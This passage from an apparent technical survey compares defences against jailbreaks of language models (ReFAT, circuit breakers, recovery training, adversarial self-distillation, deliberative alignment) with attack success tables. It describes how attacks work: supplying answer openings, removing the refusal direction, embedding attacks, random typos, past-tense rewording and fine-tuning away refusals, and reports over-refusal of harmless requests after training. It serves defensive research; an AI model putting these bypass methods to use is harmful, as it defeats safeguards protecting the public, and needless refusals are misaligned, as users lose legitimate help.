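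They trained on 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 ordinary ones and 150 from XSTest, and tested on 400 other harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates and XSTest compliance in per cent. "Direction removed" means the attacker deletes the refusal direction from the trained model. The last column gives the number of forward and backward passes per training step.

| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Direction removed | XSTest, answered | Passes |
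|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, untrained | 27.1 | 29.9 | 2.1 | 53.3 | 97.2 | 0 |
| Refusal training | 28.3 | 29.1 | 1.5 | 50.8 | 96.4 | 1 + 1 |
| R2D2 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 1.3 | 43.9 | 90.2 | 2,566 + 6 |
| Continuous | 11.8 | 16.1 | 0.8 | 36.5 | 96.6 | 11 + 11 |
| LAT | 9.1 | 20.7 | 0.1 | 45.0 | 98.0 | 11 + 11 |
| ReFAT | 13.3 | 11.5 | 0.9 | 10.4 | 97.6 | 1.5 + 1 |
| Mistral 7B, untrained | 63.5 | 69.7 | 77.4 | 85.6 | 92.4 | 0 |
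| Refusal training | 57.5 | 43.4 | 50.1 | 70.0 | 88.4 | 1 + 1 |
| Continuous | 19.9 | 45.7 | 32.4 | 67.2 | 83.6 | 11 + 11 |
| ReFAT | 16.6 | 21.8 | 28.5 | 21.1 | 88.4 | 1.5 + 1 |

ReFAT's advantage is largest against attacks that remove the refusal direction, which is the disturbance it trains on. On Llama-3, its results against GCG and AutoDAN are similar to those of continuous training and slightly worse than those of LAT. The PAIR results are the most encouraging, because PAIR rewords requests in natural language and ReFAT never trains on rewordings. ReFAT had the lowest PAIR success rate on both models, and cut it from 38.4% to 8.8% on Gemma 7B. The over-refusal figures have the weakness described above, and the training data included other XSTest requests.

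ReFAT's low compute use is a clear strength. Yu and colleagues report that it needs 1,700 times less compute than R2D2, which is true only of forward passes. Counting all passes in the table, R2D2 needs about 1,000 times as many as ReFAT, and LAT or continuous training needs about nine times as many.

They also argue that removing the refusal direction is close to the worst possible disturbance, so there is no need to search for a worse one. To test this, they compared the direction with 99 random ones of the same length and found that it ranked near the top in the last few layers. But random directions are a weak comparison when activations have thousands of dimensions. The toy model of adversarial training showed how much more damaging the worst direction can be than a random one, so a comparison with the shifts that LAT finds would have been more informative.

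### Circuit breakers

LAT and ReFAT train a model to refuse, while circuit breakers aim to make it unable to produce harmful text, whether or not it detects that a request is harmful. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) reasoned that a model must pass through certain internal states to write harmful content, whatever the prompt. Their method, also known as representation rerouting, changes those states.

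Let a₀ be an activation in the original model and a the same activation in the model during training. On harmful text x, the rerouting loss is

L_reroute = max(0, a₀(x) · a(x) / (‖a₀(x)‖ ‖a(x)‖)).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the original activation is (3, 4) and the new one is (4, 3), the loss is 24/25 = 0.96. If training turns the new one to (−4, 3), the loss is 0, and the maximum stops it from falling any further. On ordinary text u, the retain loss is

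L_retain = ‖a₀(u) − a(u)‖,

which is smallest when nothing has changed. At step t of T, the total is

α(1 − t/2T) · L_reroute + α(t/2T) · L_retain.

Training first disrupts the harmful states and then gradually restores everything else. For Llama-3 8B, α was 10, so the weight on disrupting the harmful states fell from 10 to 5 while the weight on restoring the rest rose from 0 to 5. Training acted on layers 10 and 20 and took 150 steps, or 20 minutes on one A100.

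An uncensored model wrote the harmful requests and answers. For some examples, Zou and colleagues deleted the request and kept only the harmful answer, because a model that already refuses well rarely enters harmful states when it reads a plain request. The retain set contained UltraChat conversations and XSTest requests. For Llama-3, it also contained some refusals so that the model would keep its ability to refuse.

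The loss does not specify what the model should write instead, so a model with circuit breakers may begin to comply and then produce nonsense. When Zou and colleagues gave the trained Llama-3 model the opening of a harmful answer, its activations turned away from their original direction while it was still processing that opening.

They tested the models on HarmBench requests, both plain and under nine kinds of attack. The table shows some of the success rates, in per cent, and the average over all ten settings.

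| Attack | Mistral 7B | R2D2 | Mistral 7B, circuit breakers | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3 8B, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Human-written | 77.4 | 14.2 | 6.8 | 8.3 | 0 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Translation | 34.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 19.3 | 3.5 |
| Supplied opening | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
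| Embedding shifts | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Average of all ten settings | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

The training data contained none of these attacks. General ability hardly changed, and Llama-3's MT-Bench score fell from 8.05 to 8.00. Over-refusal rose, though less than with R2D2. Of 500 harmless requests from real conversations, Llama-3 refused 11 before training and 31 after, and Mistral refused 10 before and 17 after. R2D2 refused 53.

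Protection varied with language. Attacks that translated requests into Thai succeeded 31.2% of the time on the original Mistral model, 12.8% with circuit breakers and 1.7% with R2D2. On Llama-3 with circuit breakers, the success rate was 5.0% or less in all six languages tested.

A related approach monitors the activations without changing them. Zou and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise harmful states at each token of the answer, and stopped the answer when it flagged one. Averaged over five of the ten settings, attacks on Llama-3 succeeded 6.8% of the time with the best classifier, 3.1% with circuit breakers and 32.6% with neither. None of the attacks tried to fool the classifier, so the 6.8% may be too low.

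The original results for circuit breakers also overstated robustness, at least against attackers with access to the weights. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) found that attacks on the embeddings could succeed on every request for both models, while the original tests had reported success rates of 15.7% and 9.6%. Users of a closed model can't run such attacks, but the size of the correction is a reason to treat the other original figures with caution.

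### Circuit breakers under random typos

Random changes to the text are a fair test of the idea behind circuit breakers, because they alter the form of a request without being designed to fool the model. Vega and colleagues included both circuit-breaker models in their study of such changes. The table gives the percentage of 450 SORRY-Bench requests that succeeded when each was tried in 25 changed versions, under the study's calibrated thresholds. The first row gives the percentage for a single attempt at each unchanged request.

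| Change | Mistral 7B | With circuit breakers | Llama-3 8B | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3 | 13.5 | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| String at the end | 86.0 | 22.7 | 26.0 | 12.0 |
| String at the start | 82.2 | 25.5 | 23.3 | 13.5 |
| String inside | 80.7 | 22.7 | 26.7 | 12.0 |
| Characters replaced | 86.2 | 33.8 | 33.8 | 14.2 |
| Characters added | 85.8 | 31.6 | 33.1 | 15.5 |
| Characters deleted | 85.1 | 34.2 | 40.0 | 18.4 |

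Averaged over the six kinds of change, circuit breakers lowered the success rate by 55.9 percentage points on Mistral and 16.2 on Llama-3, and R2D2 lowered it by 19.0 points on Zephyr. The drop on Llama-3 was smaller partly because its rate started lower, and circuit breakers still cut that rate roughly in half.

Circuit breakers made both models much safer on every version of a request, but much of the gap between plain and misspelt requests remained. Deleting characters raised the attack success rate on Mistral by 20 points before circuit breakers were added and by 21 points afterwards. On Llama-3, the increase fell from 16 points to 9, but deletions still nearly doubled the rate.

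That gap becomes serious with more attempts. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, trying 1,000 random changes per request succeeded on 56% of requests to Llama-3 8B with circuit breakers, while repeating the requests unchanged succeeded on 13%, so the changes caused most of the failures. The two studies used different requests and judges, but the number of attempts alone could explain much of the difference in their results. A request that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 2.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts and a 63% chance in 1,000.

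In the same test, random changes had a success rate of zero against the LAT model. LAT trains on shifted activations, which probably resemble the small disturbances that typos cause, while circuit-breaker training doesn't shift activations. Part of LAT's advantage may be that the model refuses more often in general, given its low compliance on XSTest.

### Why the form of a request still matters

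A method that acts on activations is independent of wording only if different wordings produce similar activations, and nothing in the training guarantees that they do. The rerouting loss changes the direction of the activations that arise on a particular set of harmful examples, nearly all in ordinary spelling. A misspelt request splits into different tokens and may produce activations at layers 10 and 20 that training never changed. If those activations resemble the ones that arise on ordinary text, the retain loss acts to preserve them.

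Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss to the harmful request as well as the answer, because this made the models more robust. Some of the protection may therefore depend on recognising the request, and so on its wording. The protection on the answer should be less sensitive to that wording, since a useful harmful answer has to contain much the same information whatever the request looks like. But the same information can be expressed in different forms. Yu and colleagues read the GCG attacks that still worked on their ReFAT model and found that these often led it to answer in another language, such as Italian, or in slang. They had computed the refusal direction from standard English, and they recommend using more varied requests.

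Protection also depends on subject matter. When Zou and colleagues trained circuit breakers on one category of harm at a time, protection was strong within that category and varied in other categories with how similar they were to it. Training on broad categories transferred better than training on narrow ones such as cybercrime.

Bin Safi provides direct evidence that the refusal direction can depend on spelling. In Llama-3.2 3B, removing the direction computed from Arabic requests eliminated the refusal phrase from 51% of the answers to harmful requests in English. But in the small models tested, removing the direction computed from English requests did the same for only 0% to 2% of refusals when the English requests had digits in place of letters. The result varies with the model and the script, since in three Gemma models the direction computed from Arabic script also controlled refusals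 of Arabic written in Latin letters and digits.

ReFAT would not train the model to refuse without a signal that its English examples don't reveal. Circuit breakers could similarly miss jailbreaks that weaken the model's internal encoding of harm, since they can only interrupt a harmful state that the model enters in a recognisable form. One remedy would be to add misspelt, translated and reworded harmful text to the harmful examples, and harmless text with the same changes to the retain set. Developers would then have to do some of the work of choosing perturbations, which training on activations was meant to avoid.

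## Training refusals to continue past the first words

Refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, a weakness that Qi and colleagues call shallow safety alignment. Any perturbation that changes how the answer begins can therefore undo the refusal. Developers can counter this by training a model to refuse even after it has begun to comply. The training can use prewritten openings of harmful answers, or harmful answers the model gives under attack.

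### How a changed opening undoes a refusal

The probability that a model gives a harmful answer h to a request x is a product with one factor per token:

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) · p(h₂ | x, h₁) · p(h₃ | x, h₁, h₂) · …

Training can make the whole product tiny by lowering only the first factor. Suppose a model gives a compliant first word a probability of 0.001 but, once it has written that word, completes the harmful answer 90% of the time. It complies with the plain request 9 times in 10,000, so it looks very safe. If a change of tense or a few typos raise the first factor to 0.5, the model complies 45% of the time, even though the 90% completion rate hasn't changed.

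This also helps explain why repeating a plain request can work, since sampling a first word that doesn't begin a refusal is sometimes enough. Fine-tuning also removes shallow refusals easily. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, six training steps raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and its predictions for the first few tokens changed most.

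An attacker who writes the opening of a model's answer removes its chance to refuse in the first words. Current models still have this weakness. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine of FAR.AI (2026) found in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that this model, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% when the researchers wrote the opening of its answer.

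### Why training changes the opening most

Refusals are shallow partly because ordinary training data contain no answers that start to help and then refuse. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds another explanation, which is that the training process itself acts mostly on a refusal's opening. If a model gives the right next token a probability of p, the loss −log p pushes up that token's score with a strength of 1 − p. A base model seldom opens with a refusal, so p might be 0.02 for the first word and the push 0.98. After "I cannot help with", the rest of a refusal is easy to predict, so p might be 0.98 and the push only 0.02.

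They prove a version of this for SFT and DPO. If the base model gives every later token of its training answers a probability above 1 − ε, the training signal at those positions shrinks in proportion to √ε. However, when they measured two Llama base models, the probability of later tokens levelled off at about 0.5. With ε at 0.5, the theorem's starting bound is so loose that any model would satisfy it. The measurements support the general tendency, but the theorem describes a more extreme case than real models.

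The same reasoning suggests training the model to refuse after a harmful opening. A refusal is very improbable at that point, so training on one produces a large gradient late in the response.

### Recovery examples

Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on answers that begin harmfully and then turn to refusal, which they call safety recovery examples. They collected 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal r from the original model and a harmful answer h from a copy whose safety training they had removed. Each time a request came up in training, they chose how many tokens k of the harmful answer to place before the refusal. Half the time k was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal example. Otherwise they drew k evenly from 1 to 100. The loss is

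L = −α log p(r | x, h₁ … h_k) − (1 − α) log p(y | u),

where u is an ordinary instruction, y is the original model's answer to it, and α is 0.2. The harmful tokens appear only as context, so the model learns to break off from them but not to write them.

The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, before and after this training. HEx-PHI is a set of 330 harmful requests. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct are also sets of harmful requests.

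| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied opening, 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Supplied opening, 10 tokens | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| Supplied opening, 20 tokens | 56.1 | 3.4 |
| Supplied opening, 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG, HEx-PHI | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| GCG, AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3 | 1.0 |

The model became much more resistant to attacks that supply the first words of its answer, and somewhat more resistant to GCG, which changes the request. Its general usefulness fell only slightly, with a judge preferring its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

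This comparison leaves open the possibility that any extra refusal training would have helped as much, but Lyu and colleagues later ruled it out. They fine-tuned the same model on the same safety data without the harmful openings, and attacks that supplied such openings still succeeded 75% to 84% of the time.

*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) adds a loss that trains the model to switch to a refusal at every position of a harmful answer, instead of at one random position. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) finds that recovery examples help less with DPO than with SFT, and suggests that DPO is poor at making the preferred answer more probable.

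*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies the idea to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Half of its training examples start with faulty reasoning that the model has to override. A weakly aligned model supplies reasoning that leads towards helping with harmful requests, and an overcautious model supplies reasoning that leads towards refusing harmless ones. Including both kinds is sensible because a model trained only on the first kind could learn to break off and refuse after any opening.

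### How far recovery training reaches

All the supplied openings in the first tests had 40 tokens or fewer, well within the range used in training. Longer openings get past the training more often. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested a recovery-trained version of Gemma-2 9B with harmful openings of 500 tokens. It refused between 47% and 61% of the time on four sets of requests, compared with 1.3% or less for the ordinary model, so an attacker who can supply a long opening would still succeed about half the time. They counted a refusal only if a standard phrase appeared in the next 50 tokens, so they may have missed some refusals that were worded differently.

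The position of the harmful text matters as well as its length. Lyu and colleagues placed harmful text in the middle of a refusal instead of at the start of the answer, and Llama-2-7B-Chat often continued the harmful text instead of the refusal. To train against this, they tried 32 random positions for each example, picked the one where the model was most likely to continue the harmful text, and trained the model to refuse from there. The table gives success rates in per cent for harmful text of 25 and 100 tokens. Both kinds of recovery training used 50 tokens.

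| Training | At the start, 25 | At the start, 100 | Inside a refusal, 25 | Inside a refusal, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 75.3 | 84.3 | 76.6 | 85.8 |
| Recovery from the start | 3.8 | 20.9 | 18.4 | 34.3 |
| Recovery from the worst position | 6.5 | 21.2 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Training models to recover from harmful text at the start of an answer only partly protected them against harmful text inside a refusal. Training on the worst position protected them well in the middle of an answer and nearly as well at the start. These results matter most for open models and for services that let customers write the first words of the model's answer.

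The evidence is weaker for changes to the request itself. Zhang and colleagues found that recovery training barely helped Gemma-2 9B against attacks that reword the request. AutoDAN succeeded 94% of the time against the recovery-trained model and 92% against the ordinary one. Recovery training did make Llama-2 more robust, but it also increased over-refusal. It may have failed on Gemma because rewording can obscure a request's purpose, so the model may still not detect the harm many tokens into its answer.

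Recovery training is also easy to undo. Fine-tuning Gemma on harmless Alpaca instructions for 50 steps cut its refusal rate after a 100-token opening from 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues had found that their recovery-trained model lost less safety than the original when they fine-tuned both on harmless data. The two results are compatible, because a model can lose its ability to recover and still refuse requests from the start.

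### Does the model still recognise the harm?

Training can teach a model to recover from a compliant opening only if its activations still mark the request as harmful. *From Shallow to Deep* (2026) found that this information fades. A simple classifier could separate harmful from harmless requests before the answer began, but it did little better than chance once the model had processed a compliant opening.

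Zhang and colleagues inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn into the middle of a harmful answer and read the model's activations there. Classifiers trained on these activations distinguished harmful from harmless conversations more than 99.5% of the time, but did much worse on activations at the last word of the answer. Inserting the marker also made many models stop and refuse. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token harmful opening without the marker, but over 95% of the time with it, even when the opening was 500 tokens long.

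The model therefore retains the relevant information but doesn't use it while continuing its own text. This is encouraging for recovery training, which has to connect existing knowledge to a refusal. Developers who control how a model runs can also use this finding to check answers without retraining. *ShallowDefend* (2026) instead trains the model to write an assessment of the request before deciding whether to answer, which spreads the effect of training over the whole assessment.

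### Adversarial self-distillation

Recovery examples use harmful openings prepared in advance, which may differ from those the model writes under attack. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* instead trains the model on its own harmful answers. It is a form of consistency training, but unlike BCT, it corrects the model at each point in the answer the model gave.

Each round begins with attacks on the current model. The researchers ran about 228,000 attempts on 100 harmful behaviours from HarmBench's training split, using GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN, random changes to the text and requests generated by a diffusion model. They kept up to 16 successful prompts per behaviour and attack, and dropped behaviours where the model complied with the plain request. Training then repeats these steps:

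1. The model being trained, called the student, receives a perturbed request x̃ and writes an answer.
2. A judge scores the answer, and only harmful answers go on to the next step.
3. A frozen copy of the model, called the teacher, receives the plain request x followed by the student's answer, and computes its own next-token probabilities at every position.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at each of those positions.

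At the end of the round, the student becomes the new teacher. For Llama-3 8B, the teacher also receives an instruction stating that the request is harmful and must be refused. The student never receives this instruction.

At one position of the answer, let p(v) be the student's probability for token v and q(v) the teacher's. The loss at that position is

d = Σ p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) ) + p_rest log( p_rest / q_rest ),

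where the sum covers the teacher's 100 most probable tokens, and p_rest and q_rest are the total probabilities of all the others. This is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when they match.

Suppose the student has begun to comply and has a 90% chance of continuing and a 10% chance of switching to a refusal, while the teacher's chances are 20% and 80%. Then d = 0.9 log(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.15. If training moves the student to 40% and 60%, d falls to about 0.10. Each term is weighted by p(v), so the loss most strongly penalises tokens that are likely under the student but unlikely under the teacher.

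The full loss is

L = L_harm + λ L_benign.

L_harm averages d over the positions of each harmful answer and then over the answers, with a small correction for how much the student has changed since it wrote them. L_benign, the benign anchor, keeps the student's normal behaviour close to the teacher's by applying the same measure to ordinary prompts, which both receive in identical form. The experiments used λ = 1.

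### What matching the teacher guarantees

*Adversarial Self-Distillation* defines the recovery probability r(x, w) as the chance that an answer to x ends up refusing, given that it begins with the words w. It proves that training on fixed answers need not determine this probability. Suppose a model begins with w only once in 1,000 answers, and no training answer begins that way. Two models could then have the same training loss even though one always refuses after w and the other never does. Their overall refusal rates would differ by at most 0.1 percentage points, so an ordinary test would probably miss the difference. The proof assumes that the probabilities after each opening can be adjusted independently, but in a real network they share weights, so training on one opening usually affects others.

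The main result concerns the gap between student and teacher after the same opening:

|r_student(x̃, w) − r_teacher(x, w)| ≤ √(K/2).

Here K is the expected sum of the full KL divergences at all positions after w, when the student writes the rest of the answer. By Pinsker's inequality, if two distributions have a KL divergence of K, the probability of any event differs between them by at most √(K/2). The bound follows by taking the event to be that the finished answer refuses.

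With K = 0.02, the bound is √0.01 = 0.1, so if the teacher recovers 95% of the time, the student recovers at least 85% of the time. With K = 2, the bound is √1 = 1, which guarantees nothing because two probabilities never differ by more than 1.

K is the sum of the divergence over the whole answer, so the bound is useful only for a narrow range of values. Over 200 tokens, K = 2 is an average divergence of only 0.01 per token, and K = 0.02 requires an average of 0.0001. The training loss averages over positions, so a small loss can correspond to a K too large for the bound to help. Even a student that matched its teacher perfectly would recover only as often as the teacher does. In practice the trained student recovered more often than its first teacher, which the bound doesn't explain.

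### Results against attacks

The researchers tested the models on JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of these on which each attack succeeded, and the percentage of XSTest's harmless requests that the models answered. "Plain" means the unchanged request, sampled 1,000 times. The baseline is DAT, which trains on requests from a diffusion model. Its figures differ from those given earlier mainly because this version of PAIR was stronger.

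| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Random changes | Plain | Diffusion | Best-of-all ASR | XSTest, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, untrained | 91 | 92 | 99 | 29 | 98 | 100 | 84.0 |
| DAT | 6 | 35 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 44 | 50.0 |
| Self-distillation | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 14 | 31.2 |
| DAT, then self-distillation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 35.2 |
| Llama-3 8B, untrained | 59 | 70 | 100 | 37 | 99 | 100 | 80.0 |
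| DAT | 2 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 47 | 42.4 |
| Self-distillation | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 8 | 44.0 |

Self-distillation reduced the best-of-all ASR to 14% on Qwen and 8% on Llama, far below DAT's. Most of that advantage comes from PAIR. Without PAIR, the best-of-all ASR on Qwen would be between 11% and 19% for DAT and 11% or 12% for self-distillation. On Llama, it would be between 15% and 17% for DAT and 8% for self-distillation. With 100 requests, gaps that small could be due to chance.

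The training prompts for self-distillation also came from GCG, PAIR, random changes and diffusion requests, though they covered different harmful behaviours. Llama's training also included unchanged requests, but Qwen's did not. DAT's training did not include PAIR. The test therefore mainly shows that a model can learn to withstand the kinds of attack it trained on, not that it would withstand a new kind of rewording, such as a change of tense.

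The 8% on Llama is also somewhat optimistic. The researchers trained that model for ten rounds and reported the seventh because it had the lowest best-of-all ASR on the test requests. The rate was 14% after the ninth round and 16% after the tenth. They made only one training run per configuration, so we can't tell how much of this variation is chance.

General knowledge hardly changed. MMLU accuracy fell from 78.9% to 78.2% on Qwen and from 63.8% to 63.3% on Llama.

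### Refusals after compliant openings

To test recovery directly, the researchers took harmful answers from the untrained models and gave the trained models up to the first 16 tokens of each to continue. On Qwen, the DAT model had stopped giving direct refusals by the time the opening reached eight tokens, while the self-distilled model still refused a substantial share. The self-distilled model refused more often than DAT at every opening length tested, though the gap narrowed as the openings grew longer.

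Llama did not show the same benefit from self-distillation. After eight-token openings, the self-distilled and DAT models each complied 9% of the time, but the DAT model explicitly refused more often (16% versus 6%). After 16 tokens, the self-distilled model complied 13% of the time and the DAT model 11%. The evidence that self-distillation teaches recovery therefore comes from one model and from openings far shorter than the 500-token openings after which recovery-trained Gemma failed about half the time.

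Both models trained with DAT had low compliance because, after a compliant opening, they mostly stopped abruptly or repeated one token over and over. This prevents harm, but it suggests that the models have lost the ability to continue sensibly from openings their training penalised.

### One refusal or many

Refusals also varied far less with DAT than with self-distillation. The researchers sampled 100,000 of each model's answers to plain harmful requests. DAT's Qwen model gave only 268 different answers, and one of them made up 99.66% of the total. The self-distilled Qwen model gave 99,981 different answers, about as many as the untrained model. On Llama, the counts were 161 for DAT and 72,999 for self-distillation.

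A model that has learned to refuse should assign a higher probability to all kinds of refusal, while a model that has memorised one sentence should favour only that sentence. To test this, the researchers measured the probability each model gave to a fixed collection of refusals. DAT raised the probability of its own stock refusal and greatly lowered that of all the others, while self-distillation raised the probability of every kind. Variety alone doesn't make a model safer. Applying self-distillation to the DAT model gave the best robustness on Qwen, even though 99.89% of the resulting model's sampled answers were still identical.

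### What self-distillation costs in wrongly refused requests

Before self-distillation, Qwen answered 84.0% of XSTest's 250 harmless requests and wrongly refused the rest. Afterwards, it answered 31.2%. With DAT instead, it answered 50.0%. Scores on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU did not show this damage.

Many of the new refusals seem to be reactions to alarming words. The refusal rate rose from 8% to 68% for harmless requests that use a word with two meanings, such as "killing" a computer process, from 4% to 64% for figurative language, and from 0% to 92% for requests for definitions. Nearly all these refusals were indirect, and some contained useful content. In one case the model called ending a Python process inappropriate and then explained how to do it. Users therefore lost slightly less help than the fall in XSTest compliance suggests.

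The trade-off looks better on Llama. After the fifth round, its best-of-all ASR was 23% and it answered 56.8% of XSTest, beating DAT on both measures. No fully tested round on Qwen beat DAT on both. Llama's anchor may explain part of the difference, because half of its 1,000 ordinary prompts were harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, while Qwen's anchor used only general conversations. The teacher's instruction and the learning rate also differed, so the experiment can't isolate the anchor's effect, but the result fits the earlier evidence for pairing harmful examples with similar harmless ones.

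In a one-round test on Llama, the model answered 75.6% of XSTest with the anchor and 0.0% without it. The anchored model was still almost as vulnerable as before training, with a best-of-all ASR of 98%, while the model without an anchor had an ASR of 1% because it refused nearly everything. The anchor clearly keeps the model from refusing nearly everything, but the two models differ too much in robustness to show how much it reduces over-refusal at the same level of safety.

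A comparison with ordinary fine-tuning has a similar problem. The researchers trained Llama on the teacher's refusals as fixed answers, with an anchor of fixed answers to ordinary prompts. After three rounds, its best-of-all ASR was 2%, but it answered only 3.6% of XSTest. The self-distilled model seems far more useful, with an ASR of 8% and 44.0% of XSTest answered, but it also had a lower learning rate and the anchor with harmless look-alikes. A fair comparison would give both methods the same anchor and stop them at the same ASR.

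## Training models to reason about safety rules before they answer

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers. Developers can train it to use this text to work out what the user is asking for and which safety rule applies. In principle, its refusals should then depend less on wording. Misspelling a request, encoding it or framing it as role-play doesn't change its aim, so once the model has stated that aim, it should apply the same rule and reach the same answer.

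OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced the best-known method of this kind. The paper attributes jailbreaks and over-refusal partly to two features of ordinary refusal training. The model has to respond without time to think through difficult cases, and it has to infer the rules from labelled examples because it never sees the rules in writing.

### How deliberative alignment works

OpenAI used deliberative alignment on its o-series reasoning models. It starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful, without any safety data, and then takes these steps:

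1. For each training request x, developers put the written policy s for that type of request in the system prompt. The model writes a chain of thought c that refers to the policy, followed by an answer y.
2. A judge model that can also see the policy scores the results, and developers discard the poor ones.
3. Developers remove the policy from the prompt and fine-tune the model on the remaining examples, with the loss −log p(c, y | x).
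4. In reinforcement learning, the same judge scores the model's new answers with the policy in view.

The policy s doesn't appear in the loss, so the model has to learn what the policy says and when to apply it. Nobody has to write or label the answers by hand. Adversarial self-distillation does something similar when its teacher receives an instruction the student never sees.

OpenAI illustrates the result with a request to o1 written in a simple letter-substitution cipher. The user asked for help hiding payments from the police and told the model not to print the decoded text. In its chain of thought, o1 decoded the request, compared it with the policy on wrongdoing and decided to refuse. The method is meant to handle character noise in this way, though this is a single example that OpenAI chose.

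### OpenAI's results for o1

In its o1 system card, OpenAI (2024) compared the first o-series models with GPT-4o, which doesn't write a chain of thought. The table gives the results as percentages. WildChat is a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI used some of the most toxic ones.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult harmful requests, safe answers | 71.3 | 93.4 | 93.2 | 92.0 |
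| Toxic WildChat conversations, safe answers | 94.5 | 97.1 | 95.7 | 98.0 |
| XSTest, answered | 92.4 | 97.6 | 94.8 | 94.0 |

The o1 models gave many more safe answers to difficult requests, and over-refusal did not rise. On XSTest, o1 answered four more of the 250 requests than GPT-4o, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the adversarial training methods described earlier made over-refusal considerably worse.

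OpenAI also tested the models on known jailbreaks, including those in StrongREJECT. It used goodness@0.1, which averages the safety scores of a model's answers to only the most effective 10% of jailbreaks for each request. The o1 models scored much higher than GPT-4o. But o1 and GPT-4o differ in far more than their safety training, so these comparisons can't show how much of the gain came from deliberative alignment.

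### Rewarding a safe and useful answer

Deliberative alignment trained o3 either to comply or to refuse, depending largely on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same technical details about igniting pyrotechnics. o3 gave full details when the request read like an engineering exercise but refused when the wording sounded slightly more suspicious.

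Their method, safe-completion training, became part of GPT-5's training. It keeps the first stage of deliberative alignment but teaches the model three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests safe alternatives. In reinforcement learning, each answer earns the reward

r = h × s,

where h scores how helpful the answer is and s how well it keeps to the policy, both from 0 to 1. A detailed harmful answer with h = 1 and s = 0 earns nothing. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 earns 0.1, and a safe general answer with h = 0.6 and s = 1 earns 0.6. The model therefore gains most by being as useful as it can within the policy.

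This could matter for reworded requests because the safety score depends on what the answer contains. Putting a request in the past tense may hide the user's intent, but an answer with working instructions is just as dangerous. Leaving out a clear statement of intent to cause harm can still change the answer, because under the policy the model should refuse even general information when a user makes such a statement.

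Yuan and colleagues did not test whether safe-completion training makes a model more robust to rewording. They used about 9,000 requests on sensitive subjects from real ChatGPT traffic and sorted them by apparent intent, but did not compare different wordings of the same request. Such a test is feasible, since *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025), whose Answer-Then-Check method also examines the answer, used PAIR, TAP and other attacks that repeatedly reword a request.

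The closest evidence for safe-completion training comes from dual-use requests, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. OpenAI trained two models that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion model gave safer answers to dual-use requests than the refusal-trained model, and was about as safe on the rest. Human reviewers compared the two on 2,000 requests about subjects related to illegal behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by nine percentage points on dual-use requests and ten on malicious ones, but the two models differ in many ways besides their safety training.

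### The past tense against o1

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried their past-tense attack on o1-mini and o1-preview before OpenAI published the details of deliberative alignment. The table gives the percentage of 100 requests on which each attack succeeded within 20 attempts, according to three judges, and includes GPT-4o for comparison.

| Model and wording | GPT-4 as judge | Llama-3 70B as judge | Refusal-phrase rule |
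|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, plain | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| o1-mini, past tense | 84 | 50 | 77 |
| o1-mini, future tense | 45 | 28 | 53 |
| o1-preview, plain | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| o1-preview, past tense | 78 | 50 | 82 |
| o1-preview, future tense | 56 | 42 | 60 |
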